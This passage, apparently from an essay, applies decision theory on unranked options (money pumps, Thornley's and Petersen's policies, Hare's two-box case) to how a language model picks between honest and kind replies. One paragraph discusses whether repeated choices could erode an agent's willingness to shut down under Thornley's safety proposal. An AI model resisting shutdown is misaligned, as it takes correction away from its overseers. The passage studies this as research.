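$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

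If A and B have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the trained model keeps the reference odds. Suppose the reference model sends B nine times as often as A because its earlier training favoured a comforting tone. The trained model will do the same, though an engineer who gives honesty and kindness equal weight may think she has favoured neither reply. If the system always sends its most probable reply, it will send B every time.

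The habit can also outweigh a small difference in reward. With β at 0.1, the weight on honesty has to exceed about 0.537 before the model sends A more often than B, although A has the higher reward at any weight above 0.5. If the reference odds against A-plus are also nine to one, the model sends B twice as often as A-plus at equal weights, even though A-plus has the higher reward. A smaller β reduces these effects, so a setting that engineers choose partly to keep training stable also affects how kind the model is.

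This default is a bit like Chang's drifting, since the model follows the path of least resistance, though nobody has chosen the path. It isn't a fair lottery either. To make A and B equally likely in this example, the engineer would have to give A a bonus of about 0.22 points, which would make the rewards unequal. A simpler option is to have the system detect the pair and toss a coin outside the model.

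### Matching the response to the gap

The right response depends on why the options are unranked, how much is at stake and whether there is time to ask.

| Why the options are unranked | Little at stake | Much at stake, time to ask | Much at stake, no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has supplied the weights | use a stated default | ask whoever has the standing to set them | use weights that this person set beforehand |
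| One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | use the best estimate | gather more evidence | use the best estimate |
| "Better" is too vague | pick | have someone with authority make it precise | use a meaning that someone with authority chose beforehand |
| The options are incomparable | pick | let the person affected choose, or draw lots between rival claimants | draw lots |
| The options are on a par | pick or drift | ask the person affected to commit | follow a policy that people committed to beforehand |
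| Reason permits several weightings | pick | use the affected person's own weighting | use a stated default within the permissible range |

A designer will often not know which row applies, because ignorance and a real gap can produce the same pattern of choices. This matters more in weighty choices than in minor ones, where picking the slightly worse of two holidays does little harm. On most of these views, it makes sense to ask the person affected if they are available and asking takes little effort. They may supply a weight, reveal a fact that settles the comparison, or make the choice their own. The person who asked about the novel is already in the conversation, so the system can simply ask whether they want a frank opinion.

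## Repeated and uncertain choices: how unranked options can lead to a worse result

Suppose the person who asked about the novel doesn't mind how frank the reply is, so the system chooses. Choosing B over A-plus once is defensible. But a system may also revise its work by repeatedly comparing its current draft with an alternative and keeping one of them. If it starts with A-plus, it may switch to B, since neither is better, and then from B to A for the same reason. It ends up with A, which A-plus dominates, although it never swapped a draft for a worse one.

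Philosophers call such a series a money pump, because in the usual story a trader charges the victim a little each time round. Here the loss is only 0.2 points of honesty and 0.1 of kindness, but it can be much larger. A system that follows the Pareto order may swap A-plus for B, and then B for D, because D is slightly more honest than B. Those two swaps lower its honesty score from 8.2 to 5.2 and its kindness score from 5.1 to 1.

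Allowing only weights on honesty between 0.4 and 0.6 blocks the swap to D, but a series of other swaps can still go downhill.

| Draft | Honesty | Kindness | Total at a weight of 0.4 | Total at a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 8.2 | 5.1 | 6.34 | 6.96 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.80 | 6.20 |
| Third draft | 7.3 | 4.6 | 5.68 | 6.22 |
| Fourth draft | 4.1 | 6.8 | 5.72 | 5.18 |
| Fifth draft | 6.1 | 3.9 | 4.78 | 5.22 |

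Each draft is unranked against the one before it because it does slightly better at one end of the range of permissible weights. Yet the fifth draft is worse than A-plus at every weight in that range, and worse even than C, which scores 6 on both heads.

### What the argument needs

Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that it is irrational to have gaps in one's preferences, but he needs a more elaborate series of offers than the simple pump, which permits the loss without forcing it, since the system may keep B. A system that knows both offers in advance can also refuse the first. Gustafsson thinks it should, because accepting B risks ending with A and can't lead to anything better than A-plus.

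He then builds a pump that exploits this caution. Let A-minus be slightly worse than A, and B-minus slightly worse than B. The system starts with A-plus and knows that it will be offered A, A-minus, B and B-minus, in that order. Accepting any offer ends the series. The system works backwards from the last offer.

1. At the fourth offer, A-plus and B-minus are unranked, so it might end up with either.
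2. At the third, accepting gives it B. Refusing might lead to B-minus, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B. Caution favours accepting.
3. At the second, refusing therefore leads to B, which is unranked against A-minus. The system might accept or refuse.
4. At the first, refusing might lead to A-minus, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything better than A. Caution favours accepting.

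The system takes A immediately, although it could have kept A-plus by refusing every offer. Gustafsson needs several premises to turn this into an argument against incomplete preferences.

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, or to end with A after passing up A-plus.
- A rational chooser predicts later choices and takes them into account, at least where it can reach them without making a mistake.
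- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the chooser can still reach from that point.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and the chooser's beliefs and preferences aren't, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational now doesn't depend on what the chooser will in fact do later.
- A gap survives some small worsening of either option.
- Preferences that force someone into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in every situation, and the four-offer series is possible.

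Gustafsson once rejected the fifth premise. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), he held that accepting B is permissible if the chooser then keeps it, but irrational if the chooser later takes A. He now finds it implausible that a later choice could change whether an earlier one was rational.

Given the last premise, it doesn't matter how often anyone meets such a series. That suits a theory of rationality, but an engineer wants to know whether a trained system will actually lose anything. Thornley makes a related point in *There are no coherence theorems* about the common claim in AI safety that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Money-pump arguments support this claim only with substantive assumptions, and Thornley thinks one of the crucial ones is probably false.

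### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

Thornley doubts the assumption that advanced agents won't follow a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. A system with this policy can swap A-plus for B, but it will then refuse A. It also avoids the four-offer pump. If it refuses B at the third offer, it won't take B-minus at the fourth, and if it refuses A at the first, it won't take A-minus at the second. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A-plus or B, so caution is no longer a reason to accept A.

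This reply denies the third premise, because it lets options that are no longer available affect the choice. Gustafsson considers a similar reply, on which people stick to a plan as long as they don't prefer to depart from it. He accepts that this would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. At the fourth offer, the only thing wrong with B-minus is that B was better, and caring about B when it is no longer available is like caring about a sunk cost.

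According to Gustafsson, a system's certainty that it will follow the policy doesn't help unless breaking the policy would be irrational, because his argument for caution makes no assumption about the chooser's beliefs. This is hard to accept as advice to a designer. If the system reliably refuses B-minus after turning down B, it won't end up with B-minus, and caution only makes it miss A-plus. Gustafsson may be right that taking B-minus at the last offer would be rationally permissible, but the designer needs only the weaker claim that refusing it is permissible too.

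The policy never requires the system to take an option it ranks below another available one. This is an important difference from using the same reply to defend cyclic preferences. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person could examine all the possible trades, choose a good final result and stick to a plan for reaching it, but the post acknowledges that they may have to choose toppings they like less along the way.

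*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a formal version of the reply. At each point, the system finds the plans that are acceptable under its current preferences, then discards any that were worse than another plan available at an earlier point. For instance, after the swap to B, keeping B and taking A are both acceptable, but ending with A was already worse than keeping A-plus, so the system keeps B.

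Petersen proves that this rule prevents both forced losses and merely permitted ones if the preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The guarantee covers three ways of planning, though Petersen gives formal proofs only for the first two.

- A system may look ahead, pick a plan and reconsider at each step. If the outcomes are uncertain, the guarantee requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the system plans to do afterwards.
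- A system may work backwards from its predicted later choices. It then needs no such restriction, but an ordinary rule that only removes options beaten at the moment of choice isn't enough.
- A system may commit to a plan at the start and carry it out even when it would later prefer to deviate. The guarantee then follows directly from sticking to the plan, at the price of sometimes acting against a current preference.

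These commitments only have to affect what the system does next, not create new reasons the way Chang thinks a person's commitment can.

### Would the system do better without the gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell think a system with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to remove them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they imagine sharing a pizza whose topping they can change only if both gain. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth ranks anchovy below mushroom and Lorell ranks it above pepperoni. Wentworth therefore vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any swaps are offered, they can agree to give up both vetoes. As a pair, they then rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

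The replies about the novel have the same structure, with A corresponding to mushroom, B to anchovy and A-plus to pepperoni. Suppose a system starts with D and receives two offers, each equally likely to be A, A-plus or B. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, all three are better than D. The table gives the chance of each final reply under two rules.

| Final reply | Swap only for a better reply | Also swap A for B, and B for A-plus |
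|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| A-plus | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| B | 3/9 | 3/9 |

The second rule moves one-ninth of the probability from A to A-plus and leaves the chance of B unchanged, so it is better at every permissible weight. It also ranks A-plus over B over A, as a weight on honesty between about 0.475 and 0.5 would. If offers of A-plus were twice as common as offers of each of the others, the chance of B would fall. The system could correct this by accepting only half of the offers to swap B for A-plus. Wentworth and Lorell use such randomisation to argue that a system can always gain by filling such gaps in its preferences.

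Their argument depends on several conditions. The system must be short-sighted when it considers a swap but far-sighted when it signs the contract. They admit that this combination is odd, though it could describe an agent whose designer or training process optimises its preferences in advance. The two parties must also agree about which offers are likely, since otherwise there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. And the system must be able to bind or change itself before the offers come. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch that someone else should make rigorous.

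Petersen rejects their conclusion that gaps lead to dominated strategies. The first rule in the table does worse because it considers one swap at a time. A system that compares whole plans can identify the second rule as better and follow it in this series without ranking B above A.

If the system can randomise between plans, any plan that no mixture beats is best under at least one permissible weighting. So a system that plans well behaves as if it had adopted a single weighting over any series of choices it understands in advance. Wentworth and Lorell are right about its behaviour in that series, but the argument doesn't show which weighting it will adopt, or that it must use the same one in the next series.

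This matters for a safety proposal of Thornley's, which relies on gaps in agents' preferences to make them willing to shut down. If repeated choices gradually removed the gaps, the agent might become unwilling. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices it faces. Once a mule that can't rank hay against water starts walking towards one of them, an observer can predict where it will end up, but both options were permissible when it set off. A commenter on Petersen's article objects that this means the agent fills in all its gaps at the first step. The objection has some force if the first step covers everything the agent will ever do, because the agent then has only one open choice, the initial one.

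Petersen proves that when an agent doesn't know which choices lie ahead, the gaps in its preferences don't close at all without new options. Even with new options, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how far the gaps can close.

### What a model without memory can follow

To follow a policy about options it has already turned down, a system needs a record of them. Within one conversation, the transcript may provide part of that record, but it may omit drafts the system considered and discarded. The system would have to keep those drafts, or at least their scores. The list can be fairly short, because the system can remove A once A-plus is on it. Anything worse than A is also worse than A-plus.

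A model that keeps no memory between conversations starts each one with an empty list. Suppose one person's candidate replies are A-plus and B, and another's are A and B. The model sends B to the first person and A to the second. Neither gets a reply worse than one they could have had, but the two replies total 13 on honesty and 13 on kindness. If the model had sent A-plus to the first person and B to the second, the totals would have been 13.2 and 13.1. This counts as a loss only if one person's gain can make up for another's loss, an assumption built into averaging the scores.

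To prevent it with Thornley's policy, the company would need to log the scores of the replies each copy of the model had turned down, and every copy would need to be able to read that log. The company would also have to decide when replies to different people count as the same option, since a frank verdict on one novel isn't an available reply to someone asking about another. Petersen's rule would also require the log to record which plans were open earlier and how they compared.

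Engineers can prevent pumping without a log by storing a fixed weight with the model. If the weight is 0.48, every copy will choose A-plus over B and B over A, so the model can't be pumped within a conversation or across several. However, it also no longer leaves any options unranked. A compromise is to draw a weight from the permissible range at the start of each conversation and keep it until the end. The model then has to remember only one number, and different people may still get different replies. This prevents pumping within a conversation but not across conversations.

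Another simple rule is to keep the current draft unless the alternative is better. This requires no record beyond the draft and also stops the pump, but it is the rule that did worse in the table above.

### Two closed boxes

Unranked options can also cause trouble in a single choice if the chooser doesn't know what it will get. Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) poses this problem, which I adapt here to the novel. A fair coin determines the contents of two closed boxes. If it lands heads, the left box contains A and the right box contains B. If it lands tails, they are the other way round. Someone then adds a small bonus to whatever is in the left box, worth 0.2 on honesty and 0.1 on kindness. The system must choose a box without seeing the coin.

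| Coin | Left box, with the bonus | Right box | Lead of the left box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | (8.2, 5.1) | (5, 8) | (+3.2, −2.9) |
| Tails | (5.2, 8.1) | (8, 5) | (−2.8, +3.1) |
| Average | (6.7, 6.6) | (6.5, 6.5) | (+0.2, +0.1) |

Hare argues that the system should take the left box. Both boxes offer equal chances of the frank reply and the gentle one, but only the left box adds a bonus. The left box also has the higher expected total, whatever weight someone puts on honesty. A principle in Gustafsson's book also supports taking the left box. It requires choosing one gamble over another if each result of the second is a slightly worse version of an equally likely result of the first. Here A is a worse version of A-plus, and B is a worse version of B with the bonus. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses a broader requirement of this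 kind, which also compares gambles by the chances they offer.

Miriam Schoenfield denies that the system has to take the left box. In *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014), she argues that if only value matters, and you are certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other, you aren't rationally required to choose one over the other. The system is certain of this because the replies in the boxes are unranked whether the coin landed heads (A-plus and B) or tails, so someone who looked inside both boxes couldn't recommend either one.

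Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield reach the same conclusion in *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2014). They think an option is permissible if the chooser knows that, however things turn out, its result will not be worse than the alternative's. The right box meets this condition. They and Schoenfield allow the system to take the left box but deny that taking the right one would be a mistake.

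The weak point in their view appears when the coin puts the same reply in both boxes, A for heads and B for tails. The left box, with its bonus, is then better either way, so everyone agrees the system should take it. Yet each box, considered alone, offers the same chances as before. Schoenfield, Bales, Cohen and Handfield therefore have to say that the link between the boxes' contents matters, even though the system will open only one. They can reply that a choice is always between two things, and that the link determines what the system would give up by taking either box. Hare's side has to explain why the system should ignore advice it knows it would get from anyone who could see inside.

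Repetition strengthens Hare's case. Suppose the system faces 100 such pairs of boxes, with a new coin toss each time. If weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are permissible, always taking the bonus gives a better total than always refusing it about 99% of the time. Its total Pareto-dominates the other only about 38% of the time, because an uneven run of heads or tails can leave it behind on one of the two values. After 2,500 choices, it Pareto-dominates about 95% of the time. Someone who refuses every bonus because they judge each refusal harmless will almost certainly end up with a worse total.

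### The side that expected scores take

Under the Pareto order on expected scores, the system must take the left box, because its average of (6.7, 6.6) dominates one of (6.5, 6.5). An engineer who ranks policies this way accepts Hare's position, probably without knowing that it is disputed.

The commitment comes from two features of the method. First, taking an expectation reduces each box to the probabilities of its contents, so the link between the boxes doesn't affect the comparison. Second, as McCarthy and colleagues show, any order based on unanimity among expected scores satisfies the independence axiom about mixing lotteries. The verdict on the boxes follows from these two features. B-plus means B with the bonus.

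1. A-plus is better than A, so an even chance of A-plus or B-plus is better than an even chance of A or B-plus.
2. B-plus is better than B, so an even chance of A or B-plus is better than an even chance of A or B.
3. By transitivity, an even chance of A-plus or B-plus, which the left box offers, is better than an even chance of A or B, which the right box offers.

Narrowing the range of weights makes no difference, since the left box wins under all of them. An engineer who agreed with Schoenfield would have to compare the boxes' scores separately for each way the coin could land. One box would count as better only if it scored at least as well in both cases and better in at least one, which would leave the boxes unranked. But the same test for policies would have to compare replies prompt by prompt, and one policy could hardly ever beat another across millions of prompts.

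That is a practical reason to use expected scores. The results of repeated choices are a better reason when the same person receives all the replies. Neither reason is decisive for the person who asked about the novel, because that person will open only one box.
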